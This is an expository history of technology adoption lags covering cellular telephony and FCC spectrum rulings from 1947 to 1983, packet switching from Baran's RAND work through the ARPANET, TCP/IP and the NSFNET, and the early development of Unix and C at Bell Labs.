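A car soon drives out of a small cell, so the system has to pass the call from site to site, a process called handoff. The system measures the car's signal every few seconds. If another site would serve the car better, the central switching office moves the car's telephone to one of that site's channels and reconnects the other party through the new site. Handoff requires a radio that can tune to any of several hundred channels on command and an exchange that can redirect a call mid-conversation. In 1947 nobody could build either at a reasonable price.

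### Three refused requests

In 1947, AT&T asked the FCC for about 40 MHz, enough for some 150 two-way channels spaced 100 kilohertz apart, with unused gaps to prevent interference. This was probably not a request for a cellular system. Young describes its purpose as trunking, which lets any caller use any free channel in a large group. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, written from the Bell side, notes that Bell Labs engineers were then interested in small zones mainly because they allowed low-power radios. The FCC refused the request. According to Hazlett, it preferred services that were not "in the nature of convenience or luxury".

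AT&T tried again in 1949, when the FCC was deciding what to do with the frequencies from 470 to 890 MHz. The FCC reserved them for new UHF television channels. In 1958 AT&T asked for 75 MHz near the top of that band. By then its engineers were studying a design much closer to the later cellular system. *Multi-area mobile telephone system* (Schulte and Cornell, 1957) proposed many fixed stations instead of one, and listed savings in frequencies and transmitter power. The FCC did not act on the 1958 request for ten years, although few broadcasters used the UHF channels. Hazlett reports that the FCC had planned for 2,002 television stations of all kinds in 1952, and that only 603 were on the air ten years later.

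### What the FCC's inquiry set off

In 1968 the FCC opened an inquiry into moving UHF channels 70 to 83 to mobile radio. Together with some smaller pieces of spectrum, this would free 115 MHz. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* gives the fullest record of what followed. Three groups opposed AT&T for different reasons.

Television broadcasters wanted to keep the channels, even the unused ones. Hazlett thinks they were saving them for their own later use, and points out that they eventually received vacant television frequencies for free.

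Motorola wanted the frequencies for dispatch radio, which taxi companies and repair crews use to talk to their drivers. It dominated that market, and the 1956 consent decree kept AT&T out of it. Motorola also argued with AT&T about how to design a cellular system. Davis considers this mostly a conflict over markets, and adds that the technical points turned out not to matter much.

The radio common carriers were small companies that the FCC had licensed since the late 1940s to compete with the telephone companies in mobile service. They wanted their own frequencies because they expected a large AT&T system to put them out of business. They also bought their radios from Motorola, which gave them and Motorola a common interest. Future customers had no lobby, since most had never heard of the proposal.

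In May 1970 the FCC tentatively gave the telephone companies 75 MHz, including 11 MHz for calls to aircraft, and gave private radio 40 MHz. It asked the industry to show within 18 months that a system could use the frequencies efficiently. AT&T replied in December 1971 with a detailed Bell Labs design, which became AMPS.

The FCC then changed its plan twice. In 1974 it cut the telephone companies' share to 40 MHz, gave private radio 30 MHz and held 45 MHz in reserve. It also barred AT&T from making car telephones, a ban that lasted until 1981. The *Briefing Book on Land Mobile Radio and Class E Citizens Band, 1971-1974* records that the White House's telecommunications office had advised the FCC in August 1973 to give telephone companies only 14 MHz and open 40 MHz to competition. In March 1975 the FCC let any qualified common carrier apply for the 40 MHz, but it still allowed only one system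 per city.

The radio common carriers challenged that order in court, arguing that AT&T would win the licenses everywhere because it owned the technology. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order but left open whether the plan would break antitrust law. The judges also warned that competition for a single license would cause long hearings and appeals in almost every large city.

### The Chicago trial and the second license

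Illinois Bell, one of AT&T's operating companies, applied in July 1975 to build a trial system in Chicago. Motorola and the radio common carriers objected, and the FCC took until March 1977 to grant the license. The system had ten cells covering about 2,100 square miles. Its controller was a modified No. 1 ESS, the type of electronic exchange that AT&T had first opened in 1965. About 100 Bell employees began testing the system in July 1978. The company started serving customers in January 1979 and eventually had about 2,000, who Davis reports were very satisfied.

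The trial showed that handoff worked and that people would pay for the service. It was a much weaker test of frequency reuse, because only 9 of its 136 voice channels repeated channels in another cell. Bell Labs tested reuse under crowded conditions separately in Newark, New Jersey, with six interfering stations around a single one-mile cell.

Chicago now had a working system with paying customers, but no other city could have one until the FCC decided who would own it. In 1979 AT&T suggested to Congress that each city should have two systems, one for the telephone company and one for a radio common carrier. The FCC adopted this plan in 1981 and issued the final order in March 1982, with 20 MHz for each system. The FCC's *Comments on Cellular Radio* (1981), written for a congressional committee, argued that a telephone company with no rival might have some incentive to delay the service.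 But having two systems raised costs, because a company with fewer channels at each site needs more sites to serve the same number of customers. AT&T estimated that going from 64 MHz for one system to 20 MHz for each of two raised the cost per user from about $650 to about $1,600, not counting the telephone in the car.

The judges had been right about the applications. The telephone companies settled most of their claims among themselves, but outside companies filed 194 applications for the thirty largest markets. The FCC switched to a lottery for the smaller markets, and more than 90,000 applicants entered.

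Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, reports that the telephone companies usually started cellular service a year or two before their rivals, except in Boston and Washington. Davis's dates agree. The telephone company's system in Chicago was the first in the country to open, while the one in Washington started in April 1984, four months after its competitor. Engel writes that the FCC made the telephone companies wait until it had sorted out their rivals' applications, but this seems to have been true of only a few cities.

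### How much of the delay the FCC caused

The idea dates from Ring's 1947 memorandum. The demonstration can be dated to about 1971, because Engel recalls that Bell Labs built small experimental systems with a few base stations in the two years before it filed its design. The first users were customers in the Chicago trial, nearly five years before commercial service began in 1983.

| From | To | Lag |
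|---|---|---|
| Idea (December 1947) | First use (January 1979) | 31 years |
| Idea (December 1947) | Commercial service (October 1983) | 36 years |
| Demonstration (about 1971) | First use (January 1979) | 7 to 8 years |
| Demonstration (about 1971) | Commercial service (October 1983) | about 12 years |

For the first two decades, missing components would have delayed the service even if the regulator had supported it. A mobile radio needed quartz crystals for every channel it could use. Engel describes each channel's crystal as sitting in a heated oven about an inch square and two to three inches tall, so a radio for several hundred channels would have filled the car. Frequency synthesizers, circuits that produce many frequencies from a few crystals, solved this problem, and Young dates the first practical and affordable ones to the early 1970s. The car's telephone also needed a small computer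 to carry out the system's commands, and the earliest microprocessors were still in the laboratory when Bell Labs was planning its reply to the FCC. Some people at Bell Labs doubted that the system was feasible.

The early refusals may still have done harm. More channels would have shortened the waiting lists for the old service, and AT&T might have put more people to work on the missing components if it had been sure of getting the frequencies. When Engel became interested in cellular design in 1967, he joined just two other engineers working on it. Bell Labs began a development program only after the FCC opened its inquiry.

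Hazlett sees weak interest at AT&T as part of the reason. The company had a lucrative monopoly in wired telephones and thought that mobile service would add little to it. King and West also argue in *Ma Bell's orphan* that AT&T's leaders failed to see how important wireless service would be, and call this a "competency trap". McKinsey's forecast fits that view. In 1980 the consultants told AT&T to expect 900,000 cellular telephones in the country by 2000, but there were more than 109 million. However, AT&T also had a good reason to keep the project small while it had no frequencies, and the sources do not show which reason mattered more.

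The case against the FCC is much stronger for the years after 1971. Engel says the technologies were only just emerging around 1970, but he blames the FCC for a "thirteen year delay" between the filing of the design in 1971 and the start of service, which he dates to 1984. Davis dates the start of service to October 1983, which shortens the period to just under twelve years, and AT&T would have needed some of that time for construction anyway. Hazlett cites a 1991 consultants' study which concluded that systems could have been running in 1973 if the FCC had gone straight from its 1970 decision to licensing. That looks too early, because synthesizers had barely become affordable by then and AT&T had not yet built a full system.

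The Chicago trial offers a better guide. AT&T took between four and five years to get from the firm allocation of 1974 to its first customers, including 20 months waiting for the license, so preparation, construction and testing took about three years. If the FCC had made a firm allocation early in 1972 and licensed the trial at once, AT&T might have had customers in about 1975, roughly eight years before commercial service began. This assumes AT&T could have bought good enough components three or four years earlier than it did, so eight years is probably near the top of the range.

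Comparison with Japan and Scandinavia gives a lower figure for the American delay. A system opened in Tokyo in 1979, and Davis notes that Japan and the Nordic countries both had systems operating by June 1982. Engel says that AT&T's filing had put its design in the public domain and that these countries quickly adopted it. They had access to much the same technology under different regulators, and Japan began commercial service about four years before the United States. Chicago's trial customers were making calls the same year the Tokyo system opened, so American engineers were not behind. If Japan's own launch was late for some other reason, the comparison would understate the American delay. Still, if the system was ready in 1973, it is odd that no country opened one until 1979.

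Engel and Young both worked at Bell Labs, and Davis had help from two people who had worked on AT&T's cellular plans, so these accounts probably favor AT&T. Their dates are harder to dispute than their judgments. The clearest regulatory delay is the period from January 1979 to October 1983, when the service already worked and had paying customers in one city.

### What the delay cost customers

Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate what the delay cost consumers. Customers gain from a new service when it is worth more to them than it costs, so to measure the total gain he needed to know how many people would buy at each price, up to the price at which nobody would. He collected prices and subscriber numbers for the thirty largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993, and adjusted for differences in income, population, commuting time and regulation.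 He found that a 10 percent higher price reduced the number of subscribers by only about 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.51.

Demand is hard to estimate at prices that nobody has ever charged. If the elasticity stays at 0.51 however high the price goes, the estimated gain is infinite, so Hausman counted only the gain since 1985. This came to $49.8 billion a year, with a standard error of $22.6 billion. He also made a more cautious estimate by assuming that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The yearly gain is then customers' spending divided by twice the elasticity, or 1.02. Customers were spending about $24 billion a year, so the estimated gain is also about $24 billion a year.

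He then supposed that service had begun ten years earlier, so that the 1983 market would have resembled the actual 1994 market. Using 1994 prices and subscriber numbers, he estimated that customers lost $49.8 billion in 1983 alone, in 1994 dollars. The estimate fell to $33.5 billion if prices were 50 percent higher, and to $16.7 billion if demand was also halved. He put the total loss for the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

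Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who commented on the paper when it appeared, had little confidence in its statistical model, partly because it left out competing products such as ordinary telephones and older car phones. But he accepted the cautious estimate as roughly the right size. It implied that the most eager business customer would pay about $100 a month, which seemed, if anything, too low.

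Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, objected that an earlier decision would have produced a different market, because the orders of 1974 and 1975 would have given each city one system and no competition. He also thought Hausman's allowance for higher prices was far too small, because a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991.

The objection about handsets is more damaging. Spread over three years, as in Hausman's calculation, a $2,600 handset costs about $72 a month and a $250 one about $7. Adding the average monthly bill of about $49 brings the totals to $121 and $56, so an early customer would have paid more than twice as much, rather than 50 percent more. The lowest of his three figures for 1983 is therefore the most believable. His total also assumes a delay of about ten years, and would be smaller for a delay of four to eight.

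## Packet switching, from the early 1960s to the commercial internet of 1995

Packet switching, which the internet uses, lets many computers share the same communication lines. The sending equipment divides a message into short blocks, called packets, and small computers along the way forward each packet separately. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had designed a national packet network by 1962, but AT&T did not want to build it. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, rented telephone lines and had a first link working in October 1969. Researchers were using the network in their daily work by 1972, but commercial carriers did not replace the US government's main long-distance network until 1995.

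### Packets and circuits

A telephone exchange of the 1960s reserved a circuit, or path through the network, for each call, and nobody else could use it until the callers hung up. This suited conversation, but computer traffic comes in bursts. Someone types a line, the computer replies, and the circuit is idle while the person reads and thinks. In Pelkey's *Interview of Donald Davies* (2010), Davies, a computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, recalls people complaining in 1965 about hour-long calls that carried very little data.

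Suppose each person at a terminal sends one packet of 1,000 bits every ten seconds. A line that carries 50,000 bits a second can send the packet in a fiftieth of a second. With circuit switching, the line would serve one person and be idle 99.8 percent of the time. Packet switching would in theory let 500 people share the line, but in practice it would serve fewer, because packets that arrive together have to wait for one another.

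The first four sites on ARPA's network, the ARPANET, were in Los Angeles, Santa Barbara, Menlo Park and Utah. Suppose a computer in Los Angeles has a 3,000-bit message for one in Utah. The switching computer in Los Angeles divides it into three packets and labels each with its destination and its place in the message. It sends the first and third to Menlo Park, which has a direct line to Utah. The line from Los Angeles to Menlo Park is busy when the second packet is ready, so that packet goes through Santa Barbara and arrives last. The switching computer in Utah puts the three in order and delivers the message. Each packet also carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. If noise on a line changes the packet, the checksum no longer matches, so the next switching computer does not acknowledge the packet and the previous one sends it again.

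Telegraph companies already stored whole messages at each office and forwarded them when a line was free, but this could take hours. Sending short packets over fast lines is much quicker, partly because a switching computer must receive a whole block before forwarding it, and a shorter block arrives sooner. An undivided message of 3,000 bits that takes 0.06 seconds to send over one line takes 0.12 seconds over two. If the message is divided into three equal packets, it takes 0.08 seconds, because the second line can carry one packet while the first line carries the next.

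### Why AT&T would not build Baran's network

In 1959, Baran joined RAND, a research organization that then worked mainly for the Air Force. He wanted a communications system that could survive a nuclear attack, so that American leaders would not feel they had to fire their missiles at the first warning. The telephone system depended on a few switching centers. As Baran explains in *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* (2002), RAND's simulations showed that long-distance service would fail in an attack even though most of the equipment would survive. He proposed linking every switching computer to several neighbors. With about three times the minimum number of links, nearly every surviving computer could still reach most of the others. When his colleague Sharla Boehm simulated the loss of half the network, the rest was routing traffic well again within a second.

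Baran's first scheme, in 1960, could relay only short orders between radio stations. Officers told him they needed far more capacity, so he designed a complete digital network and described it in a 1962 paper. RAND published the details in August 1964 in a series of reports called *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964).

The lags below run from 1962, although other starting dates are possible. Baran's *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* lists packets among the concepts already in his 1960 paper. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) credits Leonard Kleinrock with the first paper on packet switching theory, in 1961. Kleinrock co-wrote that history with eight others, and Davies argued that Kleinrock's early work dealt only with the older method of forwarding whole messages. Starting from 1960 or 1961 would lengthen the lags by at most two years.

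The Air Force had the money for Baran's network, but AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance communications, so RAND wanted AT&T to build it. In O'Neill's *An Interview with Paul Baran* (1990), Baran says that the digital engineers at Bell Labs had no trouble understanding the idea. He had taken his line speed from the T1 system they were developing. The managers at AT&T's headquarters were harder to persuade. On their analog network, a call could pass through at most five switches before noise and distortion made it unacceptable, and Baran's packets might pass through many more. Digital equipment like T1's avoids this problem, but AT&T planned to introduce it by replacing old equipment one part at a time, and a network with a different structure did not fit that plan.

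Baran recalls that Jack Osterman of AT&T also raised a commercial objection, saying that the network couldn't possibly work and that if it did, AT&T was "damned if we are going to allow creation of a competitor to ourselves". Baran was describing people who had turned him down about 25 years earlier, so he may have been unfair to them. But his first explanation agrees with Western Electric's rule that every new part had to work with the older equipment around it.

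Despite AT&T's opposition, RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (August 1965) urged the Air Force to develop the network, and a review committee agreed. But the Pentagon's lawyers ruled that the job belonged to the new Defense Communications Agency, which ran long-distance communications for all the armed services. Baran thought its staff knew almost nothing about digital technology. He and Frank Eldridge, a former RAND colleague who influenced communications funding at the Pentagon, feared that the agency would botch the work and make it hard for anyone to try again. In 1966 they decided to drop the project.

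### Davies and the British Post Office

Davies had the same idea independently one evening in November 1965, during a two-day seminar on sharing large computers, and wrote his first paper on it about a week later. He wanted to use lines efficiently, and the ability to survive breakdowns was a bonus. He chose the same line speed as Baran and almost the same packet length, and he coined the term "packet". When he lectured on the idea in March 1966, 120 people came, about half of them from the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones.

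Davies remembered an enthusiastic audience, but History of Computer Communications describes a few especially negative Post Office staff who became the core of the opposition. Davies told Pelkey that the chief engineer was fairly interested but always came back less enthusiastic after talking to colleagues. The commercial staff could easily show that telephone calls made more money and that data would not make much for a long time. The Post Office eventually opened an experimental service, but it charged high prices, attracted mainly universities and used protocols (rules for exchanging data) that soon became obsolete.

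Davies's laboratory had no authority to build a national network and no obvious users for one. "We had nothing like ARPA to act as our community," he said. So he built a network for the laboratory's own site, about a kilometer across. He said it was working properly by about 1969 or 1970, while the IEEE Computer Society's *Donald W. Davies* dates its completion to 1971. At its busiest it carried about a million packets a day, and the staff came to depend on its shared file storage. Davies took four to six years to get from the idea to a working network on a site he controlled.

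### How ARPA got the network built

In August 1962, J. C. R. Licklider wrote memos describing a "Galactic Network" through which people anywhere could reach data and programs at any site. That October he became the first head of ARPA's computer research program. It was too early to build such a network. Roberts (1995) recalls in *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* that in 1964 the only computers were large mainframes, each with its own separate users. In 1965 Lawrence Roberts, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, and a colleague connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California by telephone. The computers could run each other's programs, but the connection was too slow and unreliable to be much use.

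Robert Taylor, a later head of the program, started the network project in 1966 and asked Roberts to run it. Roberts refused several times because he was enjoying his research. Roberts says in Norberg's *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (1989) that ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, then pointed out to Lincoln Laboratory that ARPA provided about 51 percent of its funding. The laboratory's management advised Roberts to take the job.

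Taylor and Roberts wanted researchers to share computers and programs, whereas Baran wanted a network that could survive a nuclear war. ARPA was paying for large computers at many universities, and a program written at one usually would not run at another. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), the agency expected the network to pay for itself partly by reducing the resulting duplication.

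Most of the universities did not want to share their computers. Roberts told those with ARPA funding that they would connect anyway, and that ARPA would not buy them new computers until they had used up the computing capacity available on the network. He says that a couple of years after joining, they were delighted to share research and write papers together. ARPA could not order a university to do anything, but it had almost as much influence as an owner because it paid for the computers.

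Roberts's first design had each site's main computer do the switching. After a meeting of ARPA's researchers in 1967, the computer designer Wesley Clark suggested putting a separate small computer at each site, so the switching software would not have to run on many different machines. That October, Roberts presented his plan at a conference in Gatlinburg, Tennessee. According to Technics History's *ARPANET Part 2 The Packet* (2019), he was still considering ordinary dialed telephone calls. Roger Scantlebury, a member of Davies's group, told him about packet switching and Baran's reports. Roberts may have heard some of this earlier, since Baran's calendar lists an appointment with him in February 1967. But he probably had not read the full reports closely, although RAND had published them three years before the conference, since he still needed Scantlebury's explanation.

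The discussion also persuaded Roberts to use faster lines, which carried 50,000 bits a second. ARPA asked for bids in the summer of 1968, and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Massachusetts, won the contract that December. BBN adapted an existing minicomputer, whereas Davies had expected to need special hardware. It installed the first switching computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. A month later, a computer there sent the first message to one at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park. By the end of the year, the network had four sites.

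Roberts faced opposition much as Baran had. He recalled staff of the Defense Communications Agency booing and hissing when he gave speeches. But unlike Baran, Roberts did not need other organizations to build and run his network. ARPA hired BBN to build the switching computers. It leased most of the lines from AT&T, which already offered them to the government at a set price, so AT&T's managers did not have to believe in packet switching.

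### The first users

The network was not much use at first, because the sites had different computers and operating systems. Researchers from the sites had to agree on common protocols and write software for each kind of machine. Their working group finished the basic protocol, the Network Control Protocol, in December 1970, and the sites installed it during 1971 and 1972. BBN designed a switching computer that accepted up to 63 terminals directly, so that people with no suitable computer nearby could use the network.

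In March 1972, BBN's Ray Tomlinson wrote a basic email program because the ARPANET's developers needed an easy way to coordinate their work. In July, Roberts, who by then headed ARPA's computer office, wrote a program for listing, filing, forwarding and answering messages. Stephen Lukasik, the agency's director, became a regular user. Email was the network's largest application for more than a decade, although ARPA had built the network for sharing computers. Having programs on one computer use programs on another, one of the original hopes for the network, was slower to catch on.

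In October 1972 BBN's Robert Kahn organized the network's first public demonstration, at a conference in Washington. Two-Bit History (2021) describes 40 terminals in a hotel ballroom, where people could try the network between sessions.

First use can therefore be dated to 1972, between two and three years after the first link. The first users were members of ARPA's research community, most of whom had not built the switching network, but ARPA paid both them and the builders. The first customers to pay for packet switching themselves came in 1975.

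### Looking for a new owner

ARPA was a research agency and did not want to run a communications service forever. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman, one of the original plans was to hand the network to a common carrier, a company that sells communications to the public. According to the encyclopedia article *Larry Roberts (computer scientist)*, Roberts offered it to AT&T in the early 1970s, and AT&T declined. The article doesn't give AT&T's reasons, but packet switching already worked by then, so technical failure could not have been the reason. Technics History's *The Backbone Introduction* (2018) suggests that AT&T declined because it saw itself as responsible for the whole service from one person to another, while the ARPANET's designers wanted the network only to carry bits.

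In 1973 Roberts left ARPA to run Telenet, which BBN had started to sell packet switching. The FCC approved Telenet as a common carrier, although it would lease its lines from AT&T. It opened in 1975, about six years after the first ARPANET link, and Computerworld's *Telenet becomes available* calls it the first commercial packet-switched network. Companies used it to give employees and business partners remote access to their computers. Roberts says people had told him packet switching would not succeed commercially. In 1979 the telephone company GTE bought Telenet for about $90 million, according to History of Computer Communications' *Larry Roberts*.

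Commercial packet switching arrived much faster than commercial cellular service, partly because the FCC did not have to take radio frequencies from anyone. But Telenet was not part of the internet. It used the X.25 standard, which Roberts helped write. The large computer makers were also developing their own networks. The Computer History Museum's *2017 CHM Fellow Lawrence G. Roberts* lists separate standards from IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment Corporation.

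ARPA transferred the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency in July 1975, nine years after Baran dropped his own project because he did not want that agency to control it. BBN continued to operate the network under contract, so the agency did not have to develop the technology itself. By 1981 thousands of people used the ARPANET every day. BBN called the transfer a success, but it was not a neutral judge, since it had built the network and was still being paid to run it.

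### How TCP/IP joined different networks

When Kahn moved to ARPA (now DARPA) in 1972, the agency was also developing packet networks that used radio and satellites. He wanted to connect them to the ARPANET, but its Network Control Protocol could not address computers outside it. The protocol also relied on the ARPANET to deliver every packet, so one lost packet could halt an exchange. Radio networks often lose packets, for example when a vehicle enters a tunnel.

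In 1973 Kahn asked Vinton Cerf, then at Stanford University, to help him design a replacement, and they circulated the first version that September. Their design became TCP/IP, which has two main parts. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet an address that any connected network can use. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end, where it numbers the data, puts it in order and resends whatever is missing.

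Suppose a computer in a van on a radio network sends data to a computer on the ARPANET. The radio network carries each packet to a gateway, a computer connected to both networks. The gateway removes the radio network's labels, looks up the IP address and sends the packet on in the ARPANET's format. If the radio link loses a packet, the receiving computer does not acknowledge it and the van's computer sends it again. Neither network has to be reliable or change how it works internally.

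Kahn and Cerf first described TCP as a single protocol that both carried packets between networks and resent lost ones. After experiments with speech, researchers moved the first job into a separate protocol, IP, because a listener would rather miss a fragment of a sentence than wait for the computer to send it again. Speech programs could then use IP without TCP.

This design made it easier for new organizations to join. A university could keep its existing network and add a gateway, whereas most earlier ways of joining networks had made one network a component of another. The internet could also include new kinds of local network as people invented them. DARPA paid three groups, in California, Massachusetts and London, to write TCP/IP software independently, and within about a year their versions worked together. In a single test in November 1977, researchers sent data across the ARPANET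 and the radio and satellite networks.

The Department of Defense adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980. On January 1, 1983, every computer on the ARPANET had to switch to it or lose normal communication with the others. Leiner and colleagues report that the change, which had been planned for several years, went surprisingly smoothly. The government could set this deadline because it controlled the ARPANET. Elsewhere, DARPA had to encourage adoption, for example by paying to have TCP/IP added to a version of Unix that many computer science departments used.

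Manufacturers also needed teaching. In the early 1980s, dozens of them were adding TCP/IP to their products because the Pentagon required it in many purchases, but they had little idea how it should work or what customers wanted from it. In 1985, about 250 of their employees attended a three-day workshop with 50 of the inventors and early users. The workshop served much the same purpose as the transistor symposium Bell Labs held in 1952. The inventors also learned about problems they had not considered. In 1988, 50 companies showed 5,000 engineers that their products could work together.

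### The NSFNET and commercial traffic

The ARPANET served people with defense contracts, and other scientists could not simply join. Several groups therefore built separate networks, most of which were incompatible. In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, began a program to connect all of American higher education. The program's head, Dennis Jennings, and his advisers made TCP/IP compulsory. A university that took NSF money for a connection had to open the connection to all qualified users on campus, whatever their subject.

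The program's long-distance network, or backbone, joined regional networks that connected the universities. It began with six sites and lines of 56,000 bits a second, and ended with 21 sites and lines of 45 million bits a second. The program cost $200 million between 1986 and 1995. By the time the ARPANET closed in 1990, TCP/IP had displaced most of its rivals in long-distance computer networking.

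NSF allowed its backbone to carry only traffic that supported research and education. A company could use it to work with a university laboratory, but not to sell to customers. Two new companies, UUNET and PSINet, began selling internet connections without this limit around 1990. In 1991 they and a third provider linked their networks so commercial traffic could pass between them without using NSF's lines.

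The rule probably delayed some business uses, but it also gave private carriers a market, because they would have struggled to compete with a government network that carried commercial traffic at little or no charge. Stephen Wolff, who took over the NSF program in 1986, wanted a network that would eventually run without federal money. In April 1995 NSF retired the backbone, and the regional networks bought long-distance service from commercial carriers instead.

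### The lags and what caused them

Leiner and colleagues describe the internet as well established among researchers by 1985, so 1985 counts here as the year it reached widespread use in its original field. Most households were still offline when the backbone closed in 1995.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Idea (1962) | Demonstration (October 1969) | about 7 years |
| Demonstration (October 1969) | First use (1972) | 2 to 3 years |
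| Idea (1962) | First use (1972) | about 10 years |
| Demonstration (October 1969) | First commercial service, Telenet (1975) | about 6 years |
| Demonstration (October 1969) | Widespread use in research (about 1985) | about 16 years |
| Idea (1962) | Widespread use in research (about 1985) | about 23 years |
| Demonstration (October 1969) | Backbone's retirement (April 1995) | 25 to 26 years |
| Idea (1962) | Backbone's retirement (April 1995) | about 33 years |
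| First written version of TCP/IP (September 1973) | ARPANET's switch to it (January 1983) | just over 9 years |
| Test across three networks (November 1977) | ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP (January 1983) | about 5 years |

Most of the seven years before the demonstration were spent waiting for someone willing and able to build a network. ARPA sent the first message only about three years after starting its project. If AT&T or the Air Force had begun in 1962 and worked as fast, a network might have been running in 1965, four years earlier. The refusals probably caused a delay of four years at most, because suitable small computers were scarcer in 1962 and BBN could not have bought the one it later used. Baran's network would have had military users from the start, but few computers to connect.

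Software took up most of the next two to three years, because each type of computer needed its own version of the protocols before people could do much with the network. The lines worked, and nobody withheld permission.

A shortage of computers and users probably explains most of the long wait after 1972. Few organizations then owned a computer worth connecting. In early 1973 Roberts predicted that the ARPANET would run out of capacity within nine months, but the computers attached to it reached their capacity first. Personal computers, workstations and local networks spread during the 1980s, and the number of connected networks grew with them. The public had little reason to connect until the World Wide Web and easy-to-use browsers appeared in the early 1990s.

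The effect of the change in ownership is harder to judge. AT&T's refusal in the early 1970s hardly delayed commercial packet switching, since Telenet opened within a few years. But the ARPANET then passed to a military agency that had no reason to admit the general public, and NSF did not start connecting all universities for another ten years. AT&T might have opened the network sooner. It might also have insisted on controlling everything attached to it, as it did with the telephone network, which would have made it a poor place to develop TCP/IP.

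Government restrictions on commercial traffic mattered mainly between 1986, when the NSF backbone started, and about 1990, when companies could buy unrestricted connections elsewhere. Many companies would not have been ready anyway, because their suppliers were still learning to make TCP/IP products that worked together. The restrictions therefore explain at most about four of the 25 years between the first link and the backbone's retirement, and probably fewer.

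## Unix and C at Bell Labs, 1969 to 1984

Unix is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's other programs, divides the machine's time and memory among them, and manages their files. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues at Bell Labs had a first version working in 1969. By the second half of 1971, typists in the laboratories' patent department depended on it. Unix therefore took about two years to go from demonstration to first use, compared with five to six for the transistor and seven to eight for cellular telephony.

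Ritchie also developed the programming language C, which a program called a compiler translates into a machine's own code. The group rewrote Unix in C in 1973, which later made it possible to move the system to other manufacturers' computers.

### Files and pipes

In the mid-1960s Bell Labs joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and General Electric in building Multics, an operating system that would let hundreds of people share one large computer through terminals. Bell Labs withdrew in 1969 because Multics was late and too expensive. In *Unix*, Brown's oral history, department head Douglas McIlroy describes a million dollars' worth of equipment sitting in the attic while three people played with it. They had enjoyed using Multics and wanted a replacement.

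Unix treats every file as a sequence of bytes, each of which can hold one character. On many other systems, files consisted of records in a set format, and a program that expected a different format could not use them. Unix also makes a terminal or a printer look like a file, so a program that can read from a disk can also read from a keyboard without changes.

Pipes, which the group added in 1972, send one program's output straight into another. For example, `who` lists the people using the computer, one per line, and `wc` counts lines, so `who | wc` counts the users. `who | sort` lists them in alphabetical order. The person who wrote `sort` did not have to know that `who` existed. Users could combine small programs to do jobs that would otherwise have required a new program.

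Pipes and output redirection had precedents. Ritchie (1980) writes in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* that a system at Dartmouth College already had something very close to pipes, and that Multics could redirect a program's output. But Multics needed specially written modules to process data on the way, while Unix used the same commands people typed every day.

### Why C could move between machines

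Thompson wrote the first Unix in assembly language, which lists a computer's instructions one by one, so the code cannot run on a computer with different instructions. He also created a simpler language called B, but B programs ran slowly. B treated every piece of data as the same size, which did not suit the group's next computer, the PDP-11 from Digital Equipment Corporation.

On the PDP-11 a character took up one byte and a whole number took two, so the sixth item in a list was 5 bytes from the start if the list held characters and 10 if it held numbers. In C the programmer declares which kind of data the list holds, and the compiler works out the distance. On a computer with four-byte numbers the distance is 20 bytes, but the programmer doesn't have to change that line. To move a C program to a new machine, someone has to write a compiler for that machine and change only the parts of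 the program that depend on the hardware.

Ritchie began extending B in 1971. Thompson tried to rewrite Unix in an early form of C in 1972 but gave up, partly because the language had no good way to group different kinds of data in one table. Ritchie added one, and they completed the rewrite in the summer of 1973. Multics had already used a higher-level language. The group became interested in portability only later, according to *The Development of the C Language* (Ritchie, 1993).

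### From a borrowed computer to the patent department

In 1969 the group repeatedly asked for a large computer costing about half a million dollars. Managers never quite refused, but they never agreed. Ritchie later thought they had been right not to agree, since the group was asking for too much money for too few people with too vague a plan.

Thompson meanwhile found a little-used PDP-7 that belonged to another department. He wanted it for a space travel game, which cost about $75 a session on the laboratories' main computer. He then used it to try out a file system that he, Ritchie and Rudd Canaday had sketched on a blackboard. *UNIX: A History and a Memoir* (Kernighan, 2020) quotes Thompson as saying he wrote the three remaining parts in a week each, while his wife and son were away. Brown's history gives a month for each part. By either account, the system went from a sketch to a working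 model within a year.

In early 1970 the group asked for a PDP-11, which cost about $65,000, and proposed to use it for editing and formatting documents. Sam Morgan, the director of computing research, rejected this request too. But Lee McMahon, who worked on text processing in another part of the laboratories, persuaded his own director to pay. Morgan did not object. He believed in giving researchers freedom but not always money, and expected them to raise a strong idea again if he had wrongly discouraged it.

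The Patent Office required applications to have numbered lines, which the commercial system that the patent department was considering could not print. The Unix group quickly added line numbers to its formatting program and offered the department its own system. For the last half of 1971, three typists worked on the group's only PDP-11 while the researchers kept developing software on it. The machine could not protect one program from another, so a faulty test could crash everything. The disk was so small that the typists' work had to go onto tape every few hours. Even so, the department adopted Unix, and the research managers bought the group a better computer.

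The group spent most of the two years between demonstration and first use getting a suitable machine. It ordered the PDP-11 in May 1970, but the disk did not arrive until December. The software for the typists was ready about six months later.

### Use in the rest of the Bell System

According to Brown, several other parts of Bell Labs were using Unix to develop software by 1972. McIlroy recalls in *A Research UNIX Reader* that during the first two years people had to work beside the inventors to learn the system, which is why the group wrote a manual. Thompson personally installed customized versions for users as far away as Georgia.

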